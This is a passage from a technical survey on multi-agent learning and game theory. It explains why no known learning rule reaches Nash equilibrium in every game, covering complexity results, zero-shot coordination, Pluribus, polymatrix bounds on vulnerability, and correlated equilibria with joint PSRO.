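Another approach keeps the update simple and identifies games in which it converges. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but it is a complicated function of the weights of a network that outputs those probabilities. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, study games that are well behaved when written in terms of a hidden layer like these probabilities. They rescale each player's gradient to account for how its weights affect that layer, and prove convergence to equilibrium for both exact and noisy gradients. The result is encouraging for self-play, but it relies on assumptions about how the weights control the hidden layer, which a large network may not satisfy.

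Chao (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, extends the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition to games. In ordinary optimisation, the condition requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the gap between the current cost and the lowest possible cost. If it holds for each player with the others fixed, small gradients imply low exploitability, because no player can gain much from any change, however large. Every critical point is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

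The condition does not ensure that gradient play reaches the equilibrium. Game B satisfies it, since each player's cost is a parabola in its own choice, but gradient play moves away from the equilibrium. Chao covers cases where standard gradient descent fails and proposes modified versions that converge.

A weaker target, the first-order Nash equilibrium, always exists. It is a profile in which no player's gradient points towards an improvement within the allowed range. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) takes an algorithm that finds these equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and extends it to general-sum games. The paper also shows why one might settle for them, using a game with no local Nash equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 choose numbers x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, player 1 earns (x1 − x2)², and player 2 loses the same amount. Player 1 therefore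 wants the numbers to be far apart, and player 2 wants them to be close.

Every profile with x1 = x2 is a first-order equilibrium of this game, but it gives player 1 the lowest possible payoff, 0. At x1 = x2 = 0, player 1 could gain 1 by moving to x1 = 1, so exploitability is 1/2. If the players can randomise, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 2 chooses 1/2, and player 1's average payoff is 1/4. A learner whose policy is a single number can't represent player 1's equilibrium strategy, so it can't reach this equilibrium under any update rule.

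## Why no known learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game

Gradient play can settle at points that are not equilibria, and it can drift away from equilibria. Researchers have searched for more than seventy years without finding a rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point and is also practical to compute. The difficulty is partly computational and partly due to what the players know about each other.

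### The cost of computing an equilibrium

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that linear programming finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. With general payoffs, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even for two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have an answer, because a path through an enormous but finite graph that has a start must also have an end. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would solve every problem in the class quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding an approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-complete if the permitted error shrinks fast enough as the game grows.

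A learning rule that reached equilibrium in every game after a reasonable number of quick steps would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria, and such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. But the hardness of finding equilibria doesn't settle whether a rule could reach one after astronomically many quick steps. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, point out that some systems have easily computed steps and still end at solutions to extremely hard problems.

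### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that a large class of rules cannot. Their theorem covers rules in continuous time that meet these conditions:

- How a player changes its strategy depends only on the current profile and on that player's own payoff function. Such a rule is called uncoupled.
- The change is deterministic and varies smoothly with the profile.
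- Near an equilibrium, small displacements die out exponentially. In terms of the previous section, the matrix of derivatives of the update has only eigenvalues with negative real parts. (The signs are reversed because this matrix describes the update and not the gradient of a cost.)

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) study smooth, continuous-time learning rules in which each player's updates don't depend on the other players' payoffs. They give a game for which every such rule fails to converge to equilibrium from some starting point in at least one game with nearly the same payoffs, even though each of these games has only one equilibrium.

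In one version, three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who fails to differ earns 0. Otherwise, player i earns 1 for showing tails and a_i, a number close to 1, for showing heads. At the only equilibrium, each player mixes so that the player trying to differ from it is indifferent between heads and tails. Player 1 therefore shows heads with probability a_3/(a_3 + 1), which depends on player 3's payoff and not on player 1's.

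Suppose an uncoupled rule converged in all these games. If every a_i is 1, all three players show heads half of the time at equilibrium. If a_3 rises to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability becomes 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, and the other two stay at 1/2. The rule must not move from this profile. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so its update at this profile must also be zero in the original game. The same argument works for every a_3 near 1, so in the original game player 1's update does not respond to small changes in its own probability. By symmetry, the same is true of the other two players. The diagonal entries of the matrix are therefore all zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

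For gradient play, the eigenvalues in this game are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium.

The other version needs only two players, who each choose a point in a disc. Near the centre, each player's best response is to be twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. An uncoupled player doesn't know the other's payoffs, which might make its best response the equilibrium, so it has to move towards that point. Each player therefore moves towards a point further out than the other's, and from some starting points near the centre, they move away from the centre.

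The theorem doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so replacing gradient play with a cleverer uncoupled rule of this kind doesn't help. The assumption that players don't know each other's payoffs fits people or firms better than it fits self-play, where the developer usually knows every player's payoffs. If the equilibrium is known, a coupled rule can move every player towards it. Most self-play methods are uncoupled only because each learner trains on its own return. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own, and Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules converge there.

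### Adding memory

The 2003 theorem covers rules whose only state is the current profile. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) describes how rules with extra internal variables reached equilibrium in the same game while remaining uncoupled.

Players can use such variables to respond to where the other players are heading. Suppose that in the three-player game each player follows its payoff gradient at the profile expected half a time unit ahead, estimated from the current speed of change. If the estimates are accurate, the eigenvalues change from −2 and 1 ± 1.73i to −1 and −1 ± 1.73i, so the players spiral inwards. To estimate speeds, each player has to keep a running record of recent profiles. This adds negative entries to the diagonal of the matrix, so the eigenvalues no longer have to sum to zero.

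According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), there is a rule of this type for every polymatrix game (one made up of two-player games between pairs of players) with an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. The rule leads to that equilibrium from nearby starting points and still works if the payoffs change slightly, but it depends on the game. The 2023 paper concludes that neither side is universal, so no single rule chosen in advance can be expected to work in every game.

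### Random search

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, let the players randomise. They play the same game over and over, see everyone's actions, and know only their own payoffs. If they react only to the latest round, no uncoupled rule that stays the same over time finds a pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) in every game that has one. If they remember two rounds, this rule does:

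1. If everybody played the same actions in the last two rounds, and your action was a best response to the others', play it again.
2. Otherwise, choose an action at random.

Once a pure equilibrium has come up twice in a row, no player has a reason to move, so play stays there forever. From any other position, play has a positive chance of reaching such a state within three rounds, so it eventually does with probability 1.

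The wait can be very long. If ten players with ten actions each choose at random, a particular combination comes up about once in ten billion rounds, and here it has to come up twice in a row.

For mixed equilibria, the players look for a block of rounds that they have just played twice. Each player checks whether its own action frequencies in the block are nearly a best response to the others' frequencies, and they repeat the block as long as every check succeeds. The long-run frequencies then form an approximate equilibrium.

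The players' probabilities in each round are harder to bring to equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if players remember only a fixed number of past rounds, no uncoupled rule makes these probabilities approach equilibrium in every game. Any short history, such as the same combination of actions many times in a row, keeps recurring by chance. A player has to react to it the same way in two games that differ only in the others' payoffs, even if that combination is the equilibrium of one game and the other game's equilibrium is mixed. A player avoids this problem if it can also store its frequencies once the check succeeds and randomise with them from then on.

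These methods work by exhaustive search, and they fail under the mild and sensible requirement that no player ever chooses its currently worst action. In the three-player game, players who meet this requirement can only play best responses, and they never settle at the equilibrium.

Searching for an equilibrium can also be unavoidably slow. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that for some fixed error, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players, even if each has only two actions. With two players and N actions each, the bound is only polynomial in N. These bounds come from how much the players must learn about one another's payoffs, so faster computers wouldn't reduce the number of rounds.

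### A game whose equilibria form a ring

These results don't cover rules that use every player's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) asked in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* whether any continuous, deterministic rule without memory, coupled or not, could reach equilibrium in every game. Their counterexample is a game with three actions per player, published by Kohlberg and Mertens in 1986. The row player's payoff comes first.

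| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells, written as (row, column), are equilibria: (1, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3). From each cell to the next, one player switches between two actions that are equally good for it, and every mixture of those two actions is also an equilibrium. The last cell connects to the first in the same way, so these equilibria form a closed ring with six sides, and the game has no others.

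In the 2023 version, Milionis and colleagues prove that no learning rule for this game can meet two conditions at once. The first is that play starting at any equilibrium stays there. The second is that some continuous progress measure decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

The proof uses the Conley index, a tool from topology, but the main idea is simpler. The profiles fill a solid block without holes, so one can stretch a film across the ring inside it. If the progress measure exists, the rule eventually carries the whole film into a thin tube around the ring. The rule is continuous, so the film never tears, and its edge stays in place because the equilibria don't move. But a film that spans the ring has to cover the hole in the middle, so it cannot fit inside the tube.

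This obstacle can't arise in two-player zero-sum games. Any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other, and any mixture of two equilibrium policies for the same player is also an equilibrium policy, so the set of equilibria has no hole.

### What counts as convergence

Whether a learning rule succeeds depends on what is required of it. Milionis and colleagues describe a rule for a disc whose rim is the set of equilibria. Every point inside moves straight up until it reaches the rim, and points on the rim stay where they are. A version of this rule leads to an equilibrium from every start in the ring game. But it has no progress measure, because a path that starts just above the bottom of the rim ends at the top, and the measure would have to fall along that path yet have the same value at both ends. In practice, a tiny error at the bottom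 could push the players off the equilibrium, and the rule would then carry them across the disc to the top.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) distinguish three properties of a learning rule in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*. A rule is Nash-convergent if every path ends at an equilibrium. It is uniformly Nash-convergent if it also has a progress measure that falls at every non-equilibrium profile. It is Nash stationary if it never leaves an equilibrium.

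| Requirements | Possible in the ring game? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-convergent and Nash stationary | yes | move across the disc to the rim |
| Uniformly Nash-convergent | yes | walk to one chosen equilibrium without stopping at others |
| Uniformly Nash-convergent and Nash stationary | no | |

Even the last combination is possible in almost all games. The ring exists because of exact ties between payoffs, which make the game degenerate. Tiny random changes to the payoffs almost surely break the ties and leave an odd number of separate equilibria. A rule can then pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it from every profile, slowing to a halt at any other equilibrium on the way. The distance to the chosen equilibrium is the progress measure. Milionis and colleagues make the speed proportional to the sum of the players' possible gains, which is exploitability times the number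 of players. Exploitability sets only the speed, and the rule must know the chosen equilibrium in advance to set the direction.

### Approximate equilibria

The 2022 paper also shows that no rule converges to the ε-equilibria of the ring game, where no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. This holds for ε up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It also holds, with a smaller ε, for every game with sufficiently similar payoffs. This seems to contradict the earlier result, because most of these games are non-degenerate, so moving straight to an exact equilibrium works in them.

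The two results are compatible because the approximate version requires the rule to treat every ε-equilibrium as a final state. A payoff change much smaller than ε breaks up the ring of exact equilibria, but the ε-equilibria still form a thick ring, so the film argument still applies. A rule that moves to an exact equilibrium passes through ε-equilibria without stopping, which this requirement forbids. Milionis and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the approximate result relies on this stronger assumption.

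Training normally requires only that the learner end at a profile with low exploitability, whatever profiles it passes through on the way. The approximate theorem does not rule that out, and neither version covers rules that randomise. Milionis and colleagues note that jumping to random profiles eventually finds a good approximation to an equilibrium, although it takes exponentially long.

### What a single step would reveal

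Convergent rules therefore exist for almost all games, but the ones described so far require an equilibrium as input. Biggar and colleagues ask what would follow if a convergent rule's next step could be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game.

| If this rule had quickly computable steps | it would follow that | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to one equilibrium | P = PPAD | proved |
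| Divide the profiles into slabs and head for a different equilibrium in each | NP = RP | proved |
| Any rule with a progress measure that is also quick to compute | PPAD = CLS | proved |
| Any Nash-convergent rule | P = PPAD | conjectured |

P is the class of problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, so P = PPAD would mean that equilibria are easy to find. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and RP contains those that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with errors in only one direction. Computer scientists expect all three equations in the table to be false, but nobody has proved this. Biggar and colleagues prove that the existence of a quick rule would imply these equations.

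If a learning rule moves straight toward a chosen equilibrium, one step is enough to find that equilibrium. The current profile and the next one define a line that contains it. In a two-player game, we can write every profile on this line in terms of a single number λ. A profile is an equilibrium if no action earns more than the player's current average, and on the line each of these conditions is a quadratic inequality in λ. An algorithm can solve these inequalities quickly to find every equilibrium on the line. A quick way to compute the rule's step would therefore give a quick way to find an equilibrium, which is a PPAD-complete problem.

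When a game has only one equilibrium, the slab rule's direction at a random profile always points exactly at it. When there are several, the rule has to bend its paths so that they match at the boundaries between slabs, and the direction almost never points exactly at an equilibrium. Computing a step from a random profile would therefore reveal whether the game has more than one equilibrium, and deciding that is NP-hard.

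### Progress measures that anyone can compute

These two rules are artificial, and both arguments might fail for a rule that doesn't reveal where it will end up. The result about progress measures is much more general. Biggar and colleagues prove that, unless PPAD = CLS, there cannot be two fast programs that work for every game, one calculating the next profile and the other assigning each profile a number that falls with every step until the players reach an equilibrium.

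The proof reduces finding an equilibrium to local search. PLS is the class of problems solvable by repeatedly moving to a better candidate until no move improves it, where each move is quick to compute but the number of moves may be exponential. The two programs put equilibrium-finding in this class, because the rule fails to make progress only at equilibria. PPAD would therefore lie inside PLS. Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that CLS is exactly the intersection of PPAD and PLS, so PPAD would equal CLS.

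The theorem excludes even a rule that takes exponentially many steps, if its progress at each step can be verified quickly. It assumes that the rule reaches an equilibrium after finitely many steps from every starting profile, and that the numbers involved stay reasonably short.

Exploitability is quick to calculate when a game is given as a payoff table. So unless PPAD = CLS, no quickly computable deterministic rule can lower exploitability at every step until it reaches equilibrium in all games. Exploitability does fall steadily in continuous-time fictitious play, but that result is for two-player zero-sum games, where finding an equilibrium is already easy. In general-sum games, exploitability may still fall in a particular run, but a developer shouldn't expect to find a rule that guarantees this in every game.

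### The open conjecture

Every uniformly convergent rule has a progress measure, but some rules might have only measures that are extremely hard to compute. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that even these rules cannot have steps that are quick to compute in every game unless P = PPAD. Their main evidence is that decades of work have produced no counterexample.

Biggar and colleagues also show why the conjecture is hard to prove. The obvious approach is to query the supposed rule at a modest number of profiles and work out an equilibrium from its answers, as in the proof for the straight walk. They model this as a contest between a prover, who makes the queries, and an adversary, who claims to have a convergent rule. The adversary answers each query with a tiny step that shifts each player's probability towards actions that earn more than their average. The prover could have calculated these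 steps alone, so they don't help find an equilibrium. After the last query, the adversary fills in the rest of the rule with a straight walk to an equilibrium, changing direction only in tiny regions around the queried profiles. They prove that the completed rule converges, so the adversary wins if P ≠ PPAD. A proof of the conjecture would have to use more about the rule than its answers at a limited number of profiles.

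## Games with more than two players or shared interests

A Nash equilibrium guarantees less outside two-player zero-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player the value of the game, every equilibrium has the same payoff, and policies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired. MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, points out that all three properties can fail in other games. Exploitability is still zero exactly when the policies form an equilibrium, but a developer who has driven it to zero knows much less about how the policy will perform after training.

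In the battle of the sexes, two players each choose a or b and earn nothing if they differ. If both choose a, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns 2. If both choose b, the payoffs are reversed. Both matching profiles are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses its favourite option with probability 2/3 and earns 2/3 on average, less than in either of the other two. If player 1 comes from a training run that settled on a and player 2 from one that settled on b, both earn nothing, although each learned an equilibrium policy.

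The players can even agree about which equilibrium is better and still end up in the worse one. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a rabbit alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and another for both to hunt rabbits. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) notes that hunting rabbits yields only a fraction of the maximum reward. Exploitability is zero at both equilibria, so it gives no reason to prefer the stag.

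### The odd one out

This kind of failure can also occur without shared interests. Suppose three players each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. If they all pick the same number, nobody pays anything. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others, so the payoffs always sum to zero.

If all three players pick 0, a player who switched would become the odd one out and lose 2, so this is an equilibrium, as is all three picking 1. If the other two players pick 1 with probabilities q and r, picking 1 earns 2(q + r − 1) more than picking 0. Each player therefore does best by picking the number the other two favor on average. Self-play amplifies any slight common preference in the starting policies, so one training run may settle on 0 and another on 1.

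| Profile | Payoffs | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Three policies from the first run (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Three policies from the second run (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One from the first run, two from the second (0, 1, 1) | −2, 1, 1 | 2/3 |
| Three players choosing at random | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One player choosing at random, two from the second run | −1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3 |

The policy from the first run loses 2, the largest possible loss, in every game against two policies from the second. "Always pick 0" is a best response when the others pick 0 and the worst possible response when they pick 1, so whether it is an equilibrium policy depends on the other two players' policies. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is half the sum of two shortfalls, one for each policy. It can't be split this way here, because what a player could gain depends on both of the others.

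Choosing at random is the only other equilibrium. It is the safest policy in the game, but it guarantees an average of only −1, because the other two players might both pick 1. No policy can guarantee more, since one that matches a pair that always picks 0 more than half the time will match a pair that always picks 1 less than half the time. All three equilibria give every player an average payoff of 0, which is more than any policy can guarantee. The minimax theorem rules out such a gap in two-player zero-sum games. Two opponents from the same training run can make the same choice without planning it together.

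### Policies from different training runs

The laser-tag experiment from the first section measured this kind of failure in trained neural networks. To compare the runs, Lanctot and colleagues made a square table with a row for the run that supplied player 1 and a column for the run that supplied player 2. Each cell contains the pair's combined return, averaged over 100 episodes. The diagonal cells are for partners who trained together, and the rest are for strangers. If D is the average of the diagonal cells and O the average of the others, the loss from meeting a stranger is

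(D − O) / D.

Lanctot and colleagues call this effect joint-policy correlation. They also measured it for parallel PSRO with ten levels of policies, in which each learner trains against a mixture of earlier policies.

| Map and method | With own partner | With a stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, independent learners | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Smallest, parallel PSRO | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
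| Largest, independent learners | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Largest, parallel PSRO | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

For the middle map, the paper reports losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, but its listed returns imply losses of about 61% and 13%. The players trained with parallel PSRO scored a little less with their own partners, but nearly three times as much with strangers on the largest map. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. The loss on that map was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five, almost the same as with ten.

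A small loss shows only that policies from different runs are compatible, and two bad policies can be perfectly compatible. The measured loss also depends on whose returns are counted. In the odd-one-out game, the players' returns always sum to zero, so their combined return would show no loss. Measuring the loss there requires recording the stranger's own return.

Training against a mixture does not fully remove the problem. Lanctot and colleagues warn that double oracle's best responses overfit to a specific equilibrium if there are more than two players or the game is general-sum. This is one reason they gave every stored policy a minimum probability.

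### Coordination with unfamiliar partners

Researchers who later studied cooperative games called the problem of cooperating with partners an agent has never met zero-shot coordination. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, as in the laser-tag table. Researchers often describe these failures in terms of conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. The standard example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Policies that score well together fail with partners trained separately.

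Other-Play (Hu et al., 2020) tries to prevent arbitrary conventions. During training, it randomly relabels options that the rules treat alike, so partners can't coordinate by always choosing the same one. Suppose two players each choose one of three doors. They earn 1 if both choose the left door or both choose the right, 0.9 if both choose the middle, and nothing if they differ. Ordinary self-play may settle on the left door in half of its runs and the right door in the other half, so players from separate runs would average 0.5 together. Other-Play swaps left and right at random for one of the players, so choosing the left door earns 0.5 on average in training, while choosing the middle earns 0.9. Every run therefore learns to choose the middle door.

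All three matching choices are equilibria with zero exploitability. Cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately, favours the choice that gives the lowest reward when partners have trained together, because they can find it independently. Cross-play therefore selects among equilibria that have the same exploitability.

Most evaluations of this kind vary only the random seed, whereas real strangers would also have different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. They trained 176 Other-Play policies in Yokai, a cooperative game, using 22 versions of a PPO program that differed in details such as the network type, the learning-rate schedule and the discounting of future rewards. They discarded 11 versions that scored below 5 with their own partners. Among the rest, strangers trained with the same version averaged 4.89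 and strangers trained with different versions averaged 4.85, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

This is encouraging for Other-Play, but Wolski and colleagues tested only one game, one method and one base algorithm, and their developers all used the same learning method. MacQueen objects that such methods require developers to agree on a learning rule, which is itself a kind of equilibrium selection problem. Two developers who choose different rules may do no better than two ordinary self-play runs that settled on different doors.

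Some researchers therefore test agents with partners trained by other algorithms. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides methods for coordinating with unfamiliar partners into those that discourage conventions, such as Other-Play, and those that train an agent with a diverse population of partners so that it learns to adapt. Testing with people is expensive, so many studies use programs trained to imitate human play, and the results depend on how well those programs imitate people.

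Other-Play does not help agents coordinate when all the options are alike. If we remove the middle door, two Other-Play agents match only half the time. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes letting agents observe what their partners are paying attention to, so that they can settle on a shared choice during the game instead of in training. This works only if the partners can observe each other's attention.

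### Pluribus

In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They did not aim for an equilibrium, and in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) they give two reasons why it is a doubtful aim with six players. Finding an equilibrium takes a lot of computation, and even if every player could compute one, playing it might not be wise.

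The Lemonade Stand Game illustrates the second reason. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. At any equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but the whole pattern can be rotated by any amount, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player computes one independently, their points are unlikely to be evenly spaced. With three players, the distance to the nearest neighbour is a third of the ring at equilibrium, but it averages a sixth if each player picks a random rotation.

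Brown and Sandholm conclude that for six-player poker, "our goal should not be a specific game-theoretic solution concept". They aimed instead for a program that consistently beats human players, including elite professionals.

Pluribus nevertheless uses methods from equilibrium research. Its basic strategy comes from self-play with a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that samples hands instead of visiting the whole game. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. With more than two players, the average strategy may not approach an equilibrium, but the method still guarantees that each player's average regret tends to zero and that players stop using actions that are always worse than some alternative.

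From the second betting round onwards, Pluribus searches during play for a better strategy than its basic one. It looks a limited distance ahead and assumes that each player then chooses among four ways of playing out the hand: the basic strategy, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. This makes the program less likely to choose a predictable strategy that an opponent could exploit.

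In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. The main experiment is more relevant here because Pluribus had no copies of itself at the table. In the second, the lone human was in the position of the stranger in the odd-one-out game, so the copies might have benefited from having trained together.

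These results are good evidence that Pluribus is strong against professionals, but they do not establish an upper limit on how much a better opponent could win from it. Facebook AI, which worked on the project, notes that a player can lose in games with more than two players even when playing an exact equilibrium strategy, so finding one would not have guaranteed Pluribus against losing.

More recent work on multiplayer games also selects agents by their results against chosen opponents. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents for a four-player card game and judged them by their win rate against three copies of a fixed opponent, where 25% is break-even. Against the strongest opponent, which follows hand-written rules, the best PPO agent trained by self-play won 43.5% of its games. An agent trained only against that opponent won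 37.8%, although in principle such training aims directly at a best response to it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap may be partly luck.

### Splitting a game into two-player parts

Self-play can work well with six players, as in Pluribus, but it can also fail badly, as in Hanabi. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, look for a property of the game that explains the difference. They measure a policy by its vulnerability, which is its payoff with its training partners minus its payoff when the other players all switch to the policies that hurt it most. In the odd-one-out game, always picking 0 has a vulnerability of 2, and choosing at random has a vulnerability of 1.

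Some games with more than two players are polymatrix games, which split into games between pairs of players. If each pair's payoffs sum to zero or another constant, no-regret self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, but this isn't enough to limit vulnerability. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 can each attack either player 0 or each other, while player 0 can relax or defend. An attacker wins β from player 0 if player 0 relaxes. It also wins β from the other attacker if that player attacks player 0. If both attack each other, neither wins anything.

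At one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. If player 1 switched to attacking player 0, it would win β from player 0 and lose β to player 2, so it has nothing to gain. But if both switched, player 0 would lose 2β, so its safety depends on players 1 and 2 continuing to attack each other.

MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, subgame stability: at any equilibrium of the whole game, each pair of players must also be close to equilibrium in the game between the two of them. Let γ be the most that a player could gain by switching in any of these pairwise games. Let δ be the largest difference between a payoff in the real game and the same payoff in the polymatrix game that approximates it. With n players, the vulnerability of a policy learned by no-regret self-play is at most

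(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

In the polymatrix game, a player's payoff is the sum of one term per opponent, so the opponents do the most damage when each minimises its own term, and they don't need to coordinate. The two payoffs in each pairwise game have a fixed sum, so an opponent can take from the player only what it can gain itself, which is at most γ. The n − 1 opponents can therefore take at most (n − 1)γ in total. The approximation can add an error of δ to the payoff with the training partners and another δ to the payoff with the new opponents.

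The bound is useless in the odd-one-out game. Because the game is symmetric between the three players and between the two numbers, the best-fitting pairwise games have the same payoffs whatever the players choose. Each player gets −1/4 in each pairwise game, so the payoffs of a pair sum to −1/2 instead of zero. Each player's total is −1/2, which differs from the real payoffs of −2, 0 and 1 by up to 1.5. With these pairwise games, γ is 0 and the bound is 3, the entire range of payoffs in the game.

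The results for poker are much better, at least in a small version. MacQueen and Wright ran CFR+ 900 times on three-player Leduc poker, in 30 batches of 30, starting from random strategies, and fitted a polymatrix game to the strategies in each batch. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026 on vulnerability. The bounds were on average 2.5 times the greatest vulnerability they found when the strategies in a batch played each other. In a toy version of Hanabi, where policies from different runs work badly together, δ and γ were much higher.

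The polymatrix game only has to match the original game on the policies that self-play produces. In one of their examples, the full game can't be split into pairwise games, but it can if they remove the option of folding with a good card, which a no-regret learner stops doing. They conjecture that self-play works in Texas hold'em for a similar reason, because good players stay in a part of the game that is nearly polymatrix.

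This is a plausible explanation of Pluribus's success, but nobody can check it directly because the game is too large. The Leduc bound also covers only opponents from similar self-play runs. A bound of this kind would not have covered the KataGo adversaries, which played differently from such opponents. Ruling out such adversaries would require a polymatrix game that is close to the real game for every policy an opponent might choose.

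### Correlated equilibrium

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, respond differently, by changing the kind of equilibrium they aim for. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a distribution that everybody knows. It tells each player only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by doing something else when the others follow their instructions. If σ(a, b) is the probability that a player is told a while the others are told b, and u is the player's payoff, then for every action a and every alternative a′,

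sum over b of σ(a, b) × [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ 0.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than a correlated equilibrium because each player decides whether to follow the device that recommends actions before hearing its recommendation, and the alternative is a fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one.

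Marris and colleagues use two drivers at a junction as an example. Suppose a driver earns 1 for crossing alone, 0 for waiting and −10 for a crash. In two Nash equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always waits, which is unfair. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11. They crash in 1 of every 121 encounters on average, both wait in 100, and each earns 0 on average. If a traffic light picks one driver at random to go and signals the other to wait, obeying it is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver then earns 1/2 on average, and nobody crashes.

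When every learner in self-play has no regret, the distribution of the strategy profiles they have played also approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This holds in any finite game, with any number of players, because regret compares a player's past play with one fixed policy, and the same comparison defines a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The conditions on σ are linear, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, while computing a Nash equilibrium is probably hard. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the set of them has no holes, unlike the ring of Nash equilibria in the previous section.

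### Joint PSRO

Marris and colleagues turn this into a training method, joint PSRO. Ordinary PSRO gives each player a separate meta-strategy. Joint PSRO instead puts a probability on each combination of stored policies, one for each player. In each round, the method:

1. computes a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the meta-game;
2. trains a best response for each player against the others' part of the distribution;
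3. adds any policy that gains something, and stops if none does.

For a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player needs one best response per round. For a correlated equilibrium, each player needs one for every stored policy that the correlation device might recommend, because the recommendation gives the player information about what the others will do.

As with double oracle, if the best responses are exact, the method eventually stops, though this can take exponentially long. The final distribution is then an equilibrium of the chosen kind in the full game. The learner's loss is still its return against a fixed mixture. The stopping test replaces exploitability with the amount that the best responses gain, which is zero exactly when the distribution is an equilibrium of the chosen kind.

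Marris and colleagues tested their algorithm in small games with exact best responses and left large games with learned best responses to future work. In three-player Kuhn poker, several versions of the algorithm reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. In a trading game where two players receive the same payoff and must find a compatible exchange, versions that used an exact coarse correlated equilibrium reached the best possible total payoff, while the usual PSRO rules did not.

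### Who chooses the equilibrium

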